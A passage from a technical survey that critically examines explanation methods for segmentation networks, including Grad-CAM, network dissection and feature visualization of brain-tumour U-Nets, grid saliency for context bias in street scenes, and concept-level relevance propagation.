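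The comparison lacks a useful baseline, the network's own predicted mask. That mask would keep only the object, and the network might well recognise the object from the cut-out. If so, a high score on this test could not distinguish an explanation from a copy of the output. Chung and Ying write that they cannot fully validate the faithfulness of their maps.

### Reading the last layer directly

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues went further and gave up on heatmaps of this kind when they studied what a driving system gains from a hyperspectral camera, which records 25 bands of light. They trained the same U-Net design on 1, 3 and 25 bands, with five classes: road, road marks, vegetation, sky and everything else. Then they inspected the 32 feature maps that enter the final 1-by-1 convolution, along with each class's weights for those maps. In that layer, each map's contribution to a class's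 logit is exactly the map multiplied by its weight.

To compare the three networks, they matched the channels whose weights across the classes were most strongly correlated. In a channel that responded strongly to road, the 1-band network also mistakenly responded to some patches of vegetation, the 3-band network did so less, and the 25-band network did not. The 25-band network had fewer channels with a large positive weight for road marks, which is consistent with its lower intersection over union on that class, 89.3 percent, against 93.2 with 3 bands and 91.0 with one. It had the highest score of the three on vegetation, 94.1 percent, against 91.9 with 3 bands and 89.3 with one.

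The networks differed in preprocessing as well as in number of bands. For the 25-band version, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues divided each pixel's values by their sum, which evens out sunlight and shadow but weakens edges. They attribute the blurred road marks to this step. Their method can show which final features a class relies on, but not how the network computed them, so they also looked at an early layer that a skip connection links to the last block. There they found that the 25-band network had noisier edges and separated vegetation from other objects earlier.

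## Feature visualization inside brain and liver tumour segmentation networks

Few researchers have made feature visualizations of segmentation networks, and fewer still of medical ones. In *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2020) combined feature visualization with two other methods to find out what the filters detect and in what order the layers find the parts of a tumour. They used BraTS 2018, a public collection of MRI scans of gliomas, a common kind of brain tumour. Each scan combines four images of the same brain, taken with different scanner settings, so the networks' input has four channels, compared with three for a colour photograph. The training labels separate the swollen tissue around the tumour (oedema), the dead tissue inside it, and the enhancing tissue, which appears bright after an injection of contrast agent.

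Natekar and colleagues trained three networks on two-dimensional slices. DenseUnet and ResUnet are U-Nets with encoders taken from the classifier designs DenseNet and ResNet. SimUnet resembles ResUnet but has no skip connections and no residual connections (short links that add a block's input to its output). The table gives their Dice scores on 48 held-out scans.

| Region | DenseUnet | ResUnet | SimUnet |
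| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole tumour | 0.830 | 0.788 | 0.743 |
| Tumour core (without oedema) | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.693 |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.523 |

They were not trying to match the best networks of the time. They wanted to compare designs.

### Matching filters to tissue

Network dissection, a method developed on classifiers, tests whether a single filter responds to something a person can name. For filter $k$, one collects its activations $A^k$ over the whole dataset and finds the threshold $T_k$ that only the highest 1 percent exceed. In any one image, the positions above the threshold, enlarged to the size of the image, form a mask. If $G$ is the labelled outline of the oedema, the filter counts as an oedema detector when the mask and the outline overlap enough:

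$$\frac{|\{A^k \ge T_k\} \cap G|}{|\{A^k \ge T_k\} \cup G|} \ge c$$

In all three networks, Natekar and colleagues found filters whose masks matched labelled regions such as the whole tumour. Other masks seemed to follow the grey and white matter, which the training data did not label, so the team identified these masks by eye. They concluded that individual filters specialize in concepts people understand, and that the networks might take human-like steps. A 2024 review, *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, repeats the finding as evidence that segmentation networks work in a modular way that people can follow.

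The finding is weaker than it sounds. Natekar and colleagues give no value for $c$. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, which studied classifiers, counts a filter as a detector if it scores above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since a 600-pixel mask and a 600-pixel tumour pass if they share 47 pixels. Natekar and colleagues also removed speckle from each mask and kept only the largest connected region inside the brain before scoring it, so a filter with scattered responses can still produce one compact patch. They chose the 1 percent level partly because it gave the best-looking masks, and they don't report how many filters matched nothing.

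That level also fits badly with the grey and white matter result. Brain tissue fills far more than 1 percent of a typical slice, so if only 1 percent of a filter's values across the dataset pass the threshold, a mask that covers the brain tissue in one slice must be nearly empty in many others.

A simpler explanation for the tumour filters is brightness. Oedema is bright on some types of MRI image, so a filter that just passes on the brightness of one input channel would match it fairly well. Applying the same threshold to the scan itself, or to filters with random weights, would show how much of the overlap depends on training, but the paper includes neither comparison.

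Even a perfect match would not show whether the output depended on the filter. Later methods such as concept relevance propagation are meant to measure this dependence. One could also test it by setting the supposed oedema filter to zero and checking whether the network still outlines oedema.

### Grad-CAM from layer to layer

Because a segmentation network already localizes its object, Natekar and colleagues instead used Grad-CAM to see how the heatmap changes from one layer to the next. Their target scalar was the average output for a class over all pixels, which amounts to the Seg-Grad-CAM formula of Vinogradova and colleagues with the whole image as the target region.

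In all three networks, the heatmaps of the earliest layers highlighted the background. In DenseUnet and ResUnet, the heatmaps shifted to the brain and the tumour within a few layers, and the last few layers showed the finer segmentation. In SimUnet, the tumour appeared only near the end. Natekar and colleagues inferred that the networks work "top-down", from large structures to small ones. They compared this with human vision, where people tend to notice a large shape before the small shapes that compose it. They also inferred that skip and residual connections help early layers locate the tumour sooner.

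Much of the top-down pattern would appear whatever strategy the network used. The black area around the brain shows this for the earliest layer. If the input there has the constant value 0, a filter with bias $b_k$ produces $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_k)$ at every background position, and the heatmap there is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k \, \mathrm{ReLU}(b_k) \Big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is again the averaged gradient. Whether the background lights up thus depends on the biases and on averages over the whole image. It is a strange thing to call attention, because a filter at this depth covers only a few pixels and could not recognize a brain, let alone decide to start with the background.

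If the averaged output consists of logits, the last layer's Grad-CAM map is the network's logit map, shifted and clipped, so the heatmaps have to converge on the segmentation. Before that layer, the decoder doubles the resolution at every step, so its heatmaps can become finer simply because the grid does.

The late separation of dead and enhancing tissue, which Natekar and colleagues saw in all three networks, has a similar explanation. Heatmaps for two classes at the same layer combine the same feature maps and differ only in the weights. If a layer affects both classes similarly on average, the two heatmaps look alike, even if the layer has enough information to tell the tissues apart. Natekar and colleagues suggest that separating the tissues takes fewer parameters, but the heatmaps can't establish that.

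SimUnet provides a more direct check on Grad-CAM. Natekar and colleagues write that its middle layers "seem to learn almost no spatial information". But SimUnet has no skip connections, so all the information about a scan that reaches its output must pass through those layers. The network reached a Dice score of 0.743 for the whole tumour, which is impossible without information about the tumour's location. The middle layers must therefore have carried spatial information that Grad-CAM did not show. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM averages gradients, which can cancel a channel's weight.

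This also undermines the comparison between networks. In ResUnet, the gradient reaches an early layer partly through a skip connection, at full resolution, so an early filter that responds to bright tissue can get a clearly positive weight. SimUnet may have the same filter, but the gradient reaches it only through the bottleneck and may average out. The two heatmaps would then differ even if both early layers detected the same things.

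Natekar and colleagues suggest that information may also flow back through the skip connections to the encoder. This is possible during training, when the gradients that adjust the encoder's weights travel back along the skip connections, but not while a U-Net processes a scan, because the encoder finishes before the decoder starts. The claim about learning is therefore reasonable, but three networks are too few to support it. SimUnet lacks residual connections as well as skip connections, and is also the least accurate of the three. A fairer experiment would remove one kind of link at a time, train several copies of each version, and train a small classifier on each layer's activations to test whether the tumour's position can be predicted from them. Natekar and colleagues call for experiments on more architectures, and conclude only that the links "may play a role".

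They also mapped the networks' uncertainty, which is easier to check. They retrained the networks with dropout, which randomly switches off some units, then left it on at test time and ran each scan 100 times. The segmentation was often wrong where the outputs varied most. In one example, the network missed a tumour completely, but the uncertainty map still marked the area. These maps are computed directly from variation in the output, so they require no assumption about what a layer means. However, they show only where the network is unsure, not what it relied on.

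### The objective for a feature visualization

For the pictures themselves, Natekar and colleagues began with a random image of four channels and adjusted it by gradient ascent to raise the activation $\Phi_{k,l}(x)$ of filter $k$ in layer $l$. Without constraints, this produced repeating patterns and fine noise, just as it does in classifiers. They therefore added penalties to the objective. As printed, the formula has two slips, and the version they evidently intended is

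$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \Big\{ \Phi_{k,l}(x) - \big[ \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2 + \zeta R_{TV}(x) + \gamma L(x,s) \big] \Big\}$$

The first penalty limits extreme pixel values, with $\lambda$ around $10^{-4}$. The term $R_{TV}$, called total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, with $\zeta$ around $10^{-5}$:

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{m,u,v} |x_m(u, v{+}1) - x_m(u,v)| + |x_m(u{+}1, v) - x_m(u,v)|$$

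Here $m$ runs over the four channels and $u, v$ over the positions. The published formula omits the absolute values, and without them the penalty does almost nothing. In a row of three pixels with the values 0, 5 and 0, for example, the signed differences are 5 and −5, which cancel despite the sharp spike. Their absolute values add up to 10.

The style term $L$ pulls the image towards a template $s$, the average of all images in the dataset, with $\gamma$ around $10^{-2}$. It uses a Gaussian kernel $\kappa$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

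$$L(x,s) = \sum_{i,j} \big[ \kappa(x_i, x_j) + \kappa(s_i, s_j) - 2\kappa(x_i, s_j) \big], \qquad \kappa(a,b) = \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert a-b \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

$L$ measures a distance because it is never negative, and its three parts cancel to zero when $x$ equals $s$. The published objective adds $\gamma L$, so maximizing it would push the image away from an average brain. Natekar and colleagues describe the term as minimizing the distance, and they found that a larger $\gamma$ made the images more brain-like, so the mistake is probably only in the formula. The later *Corrigendum* (2021) adds a missing funder and changes no equation.

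The paper also doesn't define the pieces $x_i$. If they were single pixel values, shuffling the pixels would leave $L$ unchanged, and the term could match the brightness of an average brain but not its outline. Since the outline did appear, the pieces presumably carry information about position, as whole rows of pixels would.

Two more constraints act on the image between steps instead of appearing in the formula. At each step the program shifts the image at random by about 8 pixels (jitter) and rotates it by about 10 degrees. In effect, the search maximizes the average activation over many small displacements:

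$$\arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau \big[ \Phi_{k,l}(\tau(x)) \big]$$

where $\tau$ is a random shift and rotation. A noise pattern that excites the filter only when it lines up exactly with the pooling grid scores badly on this average.

### Where the brain shape comes from

The constraints had a large effect on the images. Natekar and colleagues varied them separately in their supplement and found that jitter mattered most. Jittering by only 2 or 3 pixels suppressed much of the noise and brought out shapes. Stronger total variation regularization made the images smoother. Raising the style coefficient from 0.01 to 10 made them look more like an ellipse, similar to the outline of a brain.

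That ellipse need not have anything to do with the filter. A made-up image with two pixels shows why. Let the filter respond only to the first pixel, so that $\Phi = x_1$, and replace the style term with a plain squared distance to a template $s = (1, 1)$:

$$J = x_1 - \gamma \big[ (x_1 - 1)^2 + (x_2 - 1)^2 \big]$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $x_1 = 1 + \frac{1}{2\gamma}$ and $x_2 = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the best image is $(2, 1)$, and with $\gamma = 0.1$ it is $(6, 1)$. The second pixel equals the template's in both cases, although the filter does not respond to it. Weakening the prior makes what the filter responds to stand out more, but the pixels it does not respond to still match the template. In a real image, those pixels may make up most of what a viewer sees.

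An average brain contains no distinct tumour, because tumours lie in different places and averaging many scans blurs them out. The published images also used a coefficient of about 0.01, the weakest setting in the supplement's comparison. So the style term would supply an outline and perhaps some shading, and a bright patch inside the outline could still reflect the filter. But the brain-shaped outline makes the patch look like a tumour to a person, who would see only a blob on an empty background.

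Total variation can mislead in the opposite way. It penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, so if a filter responds to fine grain in the tissue, the penalty suppresses the pattern the picture should show.

Natekar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the constrained images faithfully reflect what a filter detects, and that medical patterns are harder to interpret than those from photographs. Most people can recognize an image of fur or a wheel, but few could name a texture spread over four MRI channels. In their conclusion, they go somewhat further and write that the shapes may represent tumour structures.

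They propose working with radiologists next to find the constraints that give the most medically relevant images. Choosing constraints by how medical the images look would make them more plausible, but could easily make them less faithful. A better control, which the paper does not report, would be to run the same procedure with the filter's activation removed from the objective, or on a network with random weights. Anything that still appeared would come from the constraints or the architecture.

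### Measuring the images instead of judging them

In *Towards Interpretability of Segmentation Networks by analyzing DeepDreams*, Couteaux, Nempont and colleagues (2019) used gradient ascent to study a network that outlines tumours in CT scans of the liver. Like DeepDream, a 2015 technique that exaggerates whatever a chosen part of a network detects in an existing image, their method changes an input image step by step to raise the activation of a neuron. It returns curves that show how measurable features of the image change during the ascent, so no one has to recognize what the resulting image shows.

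The features can include a tumour's intensity or its sphericity (how close its shape is to a ball). Suppose the activation rises from 1 to 10 while the intensity climbs steadily and the sphericity stays at 0.6. The neuron then seems sensitive to intensity but, at least along this path, not to shape. The result is a number rather than an impression of a picture, so one can compare it between networks.

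Couteaux and colleagues ran a controlled experiment meant to show that the curves reveal whether a network is sensitive or robust to a given feature. A 2020 review, *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reports that networks trained on real tumours were more sensitive to clinically relevant features than networks trained on synthetic tumours, which also responded to other features. The review adds that the network was sensitive to intensity and sphericity, in line with medical knowledge.

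The comparison is better evidence than the agreement with medical knowledge, which shows only plausibility. The experimenter chooses which features mark a synthetic tumour, and so has some idea in advance of what the network could have learned. If the curves change with the training data, they depend at least partly on what the network learned. Nobody has shown such a dependence for the brain-shaped pictures.

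The curves cover only the features that someone thought to measure, and those features are often linked. If a neuron responds only to average brightness inside the tumour, making the tumour brighter also increases its contrast with the surrounding liver, so both curves rise. Changing contrast while holding brightness fixed would separate the two. A flat curve is ambiguous because the image may already have had the ideal value at the start. Gradient ascent can still produce images that no scanner would, so a curve is most informative near its beginning, while the image is close to a real scan.

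### What an activation grid would mean in a decoder

An activation grid needs one small picture for every position in a layer. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 needs 196 pictures, but the last decoder layer of a U-Net with a 256-by-256 output needs 65,536. If each picture were 64 pixels wide, the grid would be 16,384 pixels wide. Drawing only every sixteenth position in each direction would make the grid smaller, but it would lose the fine boundaries that the decoder is there to produce.

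The vectors are a more serious problem. Where a skip connection joins the decoder, the vector at each position consists of two parts placed end to end: $u$, enlarged from the coarser level below, and $e$, copied from the encoder. The search maximizes the dot product of this recorded vector $v$ with the optimized image's own vector $h$, and that product splits in the same way:

$$h \cdot v = h_u \cdot u + h_e \cdot e$$

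Suppose the context vector $u$ has length 1 and the skip-feature vector $e$ has length 3. An image that reproduces only the context contributes $1^2 = 1$ to the dot product, while one that reproduces only the skip features contributes $3^2 = 9$. The search would favour local edges and textures, even if the network relied mostly on the context to classify a pixel as tumour. The activation strength of each part determines what the picture shows, but does not indicate how important that part is to the classification. Dividing by the length of the whole vector, as some variants do, leaves the proportions between the parts unchanged.

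A separate grid for each part would avoid this at the point where they join, but not after the next convolution, because every new channel then mixes both sources. A position near the output also depends on a small patch of the image through the skip connection and on a much larger patch through the bottleneck. A small picture cannot show which route its contents came through, and the pictures for neighbouring positions would represent almost the same large patch.

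The bottleneck would be the most practical place for a grid. With a 256 by 256 pixel input and four pooling steps, it has 16 by 16 positions, close to the number in VGG-16, and its vectors come from a single source. But the grid would leave out everything that bypasses the bottleneck.

There seems to be no published activation grid for a segmentation decoder. Natekar and colleagues visualized one filter at a time. The software toolkit *TorchEsegeta* (2021) can run DeepDream on any layer, but DeepDream enhances what the whole layer detects, while an activation grid reconstructs the vector at each position. A grid would also need constraints on the generated images, and a brain-shaped prior would produce a small brain in every cell.

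### Reliability tests on classifiers

Researchers have tested feature visualization more strictly on classifiers. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found reasons to doubt it through both experiments and proofs.

They began by tampering with networks. Geirhos and colleagues built small circuits into a network that made its feature visualizations show arbitrary patterns, unrelated to how the network normally behaves on natural images. This is possible because an optimized image differs from a photograph in ways that a network can detect. A simplified unit of this kind could compute

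$$g(x) = n(x)\, a(x) + \big(1 - n(x)\big)\, b(x)$$

where $n(x)$ is close to 1 for natural images and close to 0 for artificial ones. On photographs the unit behaves like $a$. Gradient ascent starts from noise, where $n$ is near 0, and finds an image that maximizes $b$. A person who inspected only the picture would describe a function that the unit never uses in practice.

Deliberate tampering concerns auditors more than a laboratory that trained its own network. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that feature visualizations don't reflect how networks process natural input. If an optimized image and a real one activate the same unit through different paths in the network, the optimized image is a poor guide to how the network processes the real one. This matters for Natekar and colleagues, who assume that the optimized image is a good first approximation of what a filter represents.

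The most general result from Geirhos and colleagues is a proof that feature visualization can reliably explain only an extremely small set of functions, which does not include neural networks treated as black boxes. Knowing where a function peaks tells us little about its values elsewhere, so the same image can activate two filters most strongly even if they respond differently to every real scan. Feature visualization can reveal more under strong assumptions. If a filter is linear, $\Phi(x) = w \cdot x$, the best image of a fixed length points in the same direction as $w$ and reveals the filter's behaviour everywhere up to a scale factor. A filter deep inside a U-Net has many nonlinear steps before it, so we cannot simply assume that it behaves this way.

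The work concerns classifiers, but this last argument does not depend on what the network outputs, because a filter in a segmentation network is also a function from images to activations. It would be worth comparing the activations in each layer to check whether the filter's optimized images take different routes through the network than real scans do.

### Activation maximization in 2025 and 2026

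Newer work still uses similar constraints. *SALVE* (2025) penalizes large pixel values and total variation and applies random transformations at each step, though it visualizes features extracted by a second network instead of individual filters. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also uses random rotation, scaling and cropping, because optimization without them often produces noise like that in images altered to fool a network (adversarial examples).

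*Probing the Probes* visualizes directions in a layer's activations that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "cat". Two ways of finding these directions produced largely consistent pictures. The directions may agree, or the pictures may be too coarse to show where they differ, so similar pictures are weak evidence that the directions are similar.

Choosing among several runs can also introduce bias. Gradient ascent finds a local maximum, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, so different starting points can give different images. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) examined this in a network that predicts brain responses. For a brain area known to respond to faces, every restart gave something face-like, but the image with the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing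 representative images by inspection.

Choosing the clearest picture is fairly harmless for the face area, since decades of brain research have shown what it should respond to. Nobody knows what a filter in a tumour network should respond to, so choosing the clearest picture means choosing the one that best fits the viewer's expectations. The same paper warns that optimized images exceed anything in the natural distribution, and that conclusions drawn from them may reflect adversarial quirks of the network. Showing all the restarts, with their activations, would at least let readers see how much the choice matters.

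*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses the constraints themselves. It argues that hand-designed ones may introduce external biases, and it proposes a replacement, EnergyDPS, based on staying as close as possible to the distribution of natural images. In the textbook form of this idea, $p(x)$ is the probability of a natural image and $f(x)$ the activation of the unit. Among all distributions with a given average activation, the one closest to $p$ (by a standard measure called KL divergence) is

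$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)}$$

With $\beta = 0$, this gives ordinary images. As $\beta$ grows, images that excite the unit become more likely.

For a brain tumour network, $p$ would be a model of brain scans, and nearly every sample would look like a brain. The brain shape would still come from the prior, but one could compare samples at $\beta = 0$ with samples at higher $\beta$ and attribute only the difference to the filter. This works only if $p$ is accurate. A model trained on too few scans with unusual tumours would tend to leave those tumours out of the samples, even if the filter responded to them strongly.

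## Finding context dependence in street-scene segmentation

A patch of grey asphalt can be road or sidewalk, and the patch alone is often not enough to tell which, but a car parked on it helps. Context dependence means that the label a network gives an object depends partly on the object's surroundings. The segmentation output doesn't show this influence, so a user would learn something new from a heatmap that explained a "rider" label by highlighting the bicycle under the rider, provided the heatmap was correct.

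Checking whether an explanation is correct requires a case where researchers already know what the network relies on. When Seg-Grad-CAM highlighted a tree to explain the class Sky, nobody knew whether the network had used the tree. Researchers can create a case with a known answer by planting a bias in the training data. They make one class always appear with a particular background, confirm that the network has learned the link, and then see whether the explanation highlights that background.

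### Networks that label objects by their surroundings

Context dependence can be measured without a heatmap. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) removed one object at a time from photographs of everyday scenes in the ADE20k dataset, and a separate network filled the gap with a plausible background. They then checked how well UperNet, a segmentation network, still labelled everything else. Removing the cars changed accuracy on road by more than a set threshold in 21 percent of cases, and on sidewalk in 22 percent.

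UperNet also segmented roads and sidewalks less accurately in unedited photographs without cars. Its intersection over union was 0.86 for road and 0.67 for sidewalk in 258 images with a car, but 0.68 and 0.40 in 149 images without one. Car-free photographs might be harder for other reasons, but the missing cars probably explain at least part of the gap. When Shetty and colleagues trained a copy of the network on images with objects removed, the copy scored 0.72 and 0.46 on the car-free photographs and about the same as the original on the others.

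Planted biases have the same effect on U-Nets. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, pasted landbirds and waterbirds onto backgrounds of land or water and trained U-Nets to outline each bird and name its type. In one version of the training data the type had no relation to the background, and in the other the two matched 95 percent of the time. The test images were balanced. With a standard convolutional encoder and loss, training on the biased version raised the share of bird pixels labelled as the wrong type of bird from 5.7 to 12.6 percent, while the share missed altogether rose only from 2.6 to 4.0 percent. The networks still found the birds but more often classified them by the background, which a heatmap that only retraced the bird's outline would not show.

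### Grid saliency

*Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) presents an explanation method specifically for context. It adapts a technique that Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced for classifiers in 2017, which searches for the smallest part of an image that preserves the prediction. Grid saliency keeps the object visible throughout and searches only for the smallest part of the object's surroundings that preserves its prediction.

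Let $M$ be the target region, $x$ the image, and $x_M$ a version in which everything outside $M$ is a uniform grey. A mask $m$ has values between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the surroundings comes back:

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot x_M$$

The method looks for the mask that minimizes

$$\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{u \in M} \max\big( f_c(x)_u - f_c(\tilde{x})_u,\; 0 \big)$$

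where $f_c(x)_u$ is the probability of class $c$ at pixel $u$. The first term charges for every bit of context the mask restores. The second is the average loss of probability inside the object compared with the original image.

Suppose the network gives a rider an average probability of 0.9 in the full photograph and 0.5 on plain grey. With an empty mask, the second term is 0.4. Suppose also that each restored grid cell adds 0.05 to the first term. If restoring the cell with the bicycle brings the probability back to 0.8, the total falls to 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. A second cell that raises the probability by another 0.03 would increase the total to 0.17, so the optimization leaves it out. The strength $\lambda$ sets how much a cell must raise the probability to be included in the mask.

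The mask is a coarse grid, 4 by 4 cells for small synthetic images and 16 by 32 for street scenes, which the program enlarges to the size of the image. Gradient descent adjusts the cell values. In the synthetic experiments, the cells start at 0.5, and the program compares the resulting mask with an empty one and keeps whichever has the lower total.

An empty map means that the object is recognizable on its own, though its surroundings may still have influenced the prediction. If a network can identify a rider either by posture or by the bicycle, posture alone preserves the prediction and the bicycle never appears in the map, even though a strange background might still have changed the label. Because of the zero in the second term, the map also omits context that lowers the probability of the class. Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only evidence in favour of the class.

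### A planted texture

For the test with a known answer, Hoyer and colleagues generated grey images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each showed a handwritten digit filled with one texture, on a background with a second texture in the upper half and a third in the lower half. A U-Net had to outline the digit and name it. In the unbiased data, any of the 25 textures could appear with any digit.

In the biased data, one digit always appeared with a certain texture in either the upper or lower half of the background, chosen at random. That texture also appeared with other digits when the bias was weak, but not when it was strong. Hoyer and colleagues used five textures with each of the ten digits and generated the training data with five random seeds.

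The researchers first checked that the networks had learned the link between the texture and the digit. On unbiased test images, accuracy fell for the biased digit, and it fell further when the bias was strong. This check was needed because a heatmap that didn't highlight the texture could be correct if the network had not learned to use it. Accuracy also fell for some similar-looking digits, such as four when nine was the biased digit. The heatmaps did not show this side effect because it comes from evidence against a class.

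Two scores, detection and localization, measured the explanations. Detection is the average heatmap value outside the digit, which should be high for the biased digit and low for the rest. Localization is the share of the heatmap value outside the digit that falls in the half with the planted texture. A map unaffected by the texture would score about 0.5.

Hoyer and colleagues compared their method with three gradient methods from work on classifiers, using the mean class score inside $M$ as the target scalar. The first is the plain input gradient. The second, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of 25 noisy copies of the image, and the third, integrated gradients, averages them over 25 versions that range from black to full brightness. They blurred the results of all three to the resolution of their grid to make the comparison fairer.

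Grid saliency scored above 0.9 on localization for both the strong and the weak bias, while the three gradient methods stayed near 0.5. On detection, integrated gradients did about as well as grid saliency for the biased digit but also gave high values for unbiased ones, so a user would struggle to set a threshold that separates them. The other two gradient methods did not detect the bias reliably, and their results depended heavily on the texture. Results were similar for U-Nets with three different encoders.

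So one classifier method recovered a known cause when applied to segmentation, while three others did not on the same networks. This is some of the best evidence that explanations from a transferred method can be faithful. A metric that penalizes attribution outside the object would have given the correct explanation a worse score.

The task was easy in one respect, though. The planted cue filled half the background, and the boundary between the halves coincided with a boundary of the 4-by-4 grid, so localization only required choosing between top and bottom. The result doesn't show how well the method would find a cue as small as a marker in the corner of a scan. The paper's formula for integrated gradients also leaves out a standard step, which is to multiply the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the black starting point. Grad-CAM was not among the competitors, although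 people use it on segmentation networks far more than any of the three.

### Riders, bicycles and strollers

Hoyer and colleagues then applied grid saliency to a DeepLabv3+ network on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. For every sufficiently large object, they added up the heatmap values on each class of surroundings. As a baseline, they did the same for a band of fixed total area around the objects, which shows what tends to be nearby whether or not the network uses it. Compared with this baseline, the heatmaps for riders shifted from road, vegetation and buildings to bicycles. Those for cars concentrated on road, sidewalk and other cars.

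The most suggestive results come from comparing correct and mistaken labels. When the network correctly labelled a rider, 22 percent of the context value fell on bicycles. When it mistook a rider for a pedestrian (the class "person"), 10 percent fell on bicycles, and buildings had the largest share at 24 percent. For pedestrians, the share on bicycles was 3 percent when the network labelled them correctly and 18 percent when it mistook them for riders. In one photograph, the network labelled a pedestrian's arms, head and shoulders as "rider", and the map for those parts highlighted the arms and a stroller's handles. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that the handles resembled those of a bicycle.

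These percentages are harder to interpret than the digit scores. Riders whom the network mistook for pedestrians may have had less of a bicycle visible around them in the image, and the analysis of mistakes has no baseline for what was nearby. Some groups are tiny, with only 8 images for cars mistaken for motorcycles. The statistics also exclude objects with empty maps and optimizations that did not restore the prediction well enough, so they cover only cases where context mattered and the method worked.

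Painting out the bicycle or the stroller and running the network again would settle whether the network depended on it in a given image. Hoyer and colleagues did something similar with a COCO photograph of a cow on a road. The network had labelled the cow a horse, and the heatmap highlighted the surroundings. When they removed the surroundings, the network labelled it a cow.

### Relevance propagation from a mask

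A map of locations leaves open what the network recognized there. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, set out to answer both questions with L-CRP. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, another method from work on classifiers. LRP starts with the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

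$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, usually its activation times the connecting weight. If two units contribute 6 and −2 to a unit with relevance 4, they receive relevances of 6 and −2. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the units contribute 6 and −5.9 to a unit with relevance 1, they receive 60 and −59.

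Dreyer and colleagues compared three remedies. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator. LRP-z⁺ ignores negative contributions, so in the first example one unit gets 4 and the other 0. LRP-γ lies between these two. It strengthens the positive contributions, giving about 5.5 and −1.5 with the usual setting. All three sets of shares add up to 4, or nearly so, but divide it differently, so a correct total doesn't prove that the division is correct.

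For a segmentation network, relevance propagation starts from the predicted mask. Each pixel that the network assigned to the class being explained starts with its logit as relevance, and all other pixels start with zero. This corresponds to the summed logits that Seg-Grad-CAM uses as its target scalar. Relevance flows back through both the skip connections and the deeper layers, so the final heatmap includes evidence that a Grad-CAM map of the bottleneck would omit.

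The resulting heatmap can still look much like the segmentation, which is a familiar weakness. For a bus in one photograph, it covered the whole bus. L-CRP therefore splits the heatmap by channel. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of one channel, sets that of all others to zero, and propagates what remains down to the pixels. Dreyer and colleagues find out what a channel responds to by collecting the real images in which it received the most relevance, instead of generating artificial ones as feature visualization does. For the bus, one leading channel corresponded to wheels and another to the yellow and black of American school buses.

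### Testing the channel rankings

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether the channels with high relevance mattered by switching channels off one after another, highest ranked first, and recording how far the logits inside the mask fell. They applied the test to a U-Net for Cityscapes, a DeepLabV3+ for everyday photographs, and two object detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, which draw boxes instead of outlines. The table gives the effect averaged over many layers and 100 predictions per network, and higher values are better.

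| Ranking by | U-Net | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-ε | 4.54 | 3.25 | 2.43 | 1.42 |
| LRP-γ | 4.51 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 1.34 |
| LRP-z⁺ | 4.24 | 2.52 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.41 | 3.79 | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| Gradient | 4.45 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| Activation | 2.83 | 2.10 | 1.49 | 0.82 |

Ranking channels by activation was clearly worst on every network. As with the tumour filters, a channel can respond strongly without the prediction depending on it. Among the other rankings, LRP-ε was best on three networks, but Grad-CAM was best on DeepLabV3+ and close behind on the U-Net.

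Grad-CAM performs well here partly because the test gives each channel a single score, summed over all positions, so a method isn't penalized for placing a channel's influence in the wrong part of the image. The table therefore supports using Grad-CAM to rank channels, but not using it as a heatmap.

The small differences on the U-Net are also fragile. In the 2022 preprint of the same work, Dreyer and colleagues started the propagation with a 1 at every pixel of the mask instead of the pixel's logit, and ranked LRP-γ first and LRP-ε below both the plain gradient and LRP-z⁺. That U-Net was not a strong network either, with a mean intersection over union of 35.1 percent. The preprint also reports that channels in deeper layers of the U-Net's encoder seemed to matter less. Dreyer and colleagues inferred that the network detects many of its features in the early layers, in which case a bottleneck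 heatmap would miss many of them.

### Context scores, frisbees and dogs

To find channels that represent an object's surroundings, Dreyer and colleagues gave each channel a context score, the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object. They compared this score with how much the channel's relevance changed when they altered the background with noise, grey or random colours. On the U-Net, the typical gap between the two measures was 19.8 percentage points for L-CRP, 27.8 for Grad-CAM and 47.6 for raw activations. On DeepLabV3+, the gaps were 18.0, 24.1 and 35.5.

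L-CRP therefore locates context more accurately by this standard, but the standard is somewhat biased towards L-CRP because it relies on relevance being a good measure of influence. It measures the change in a channel's relevance instead of the change in the network's output.

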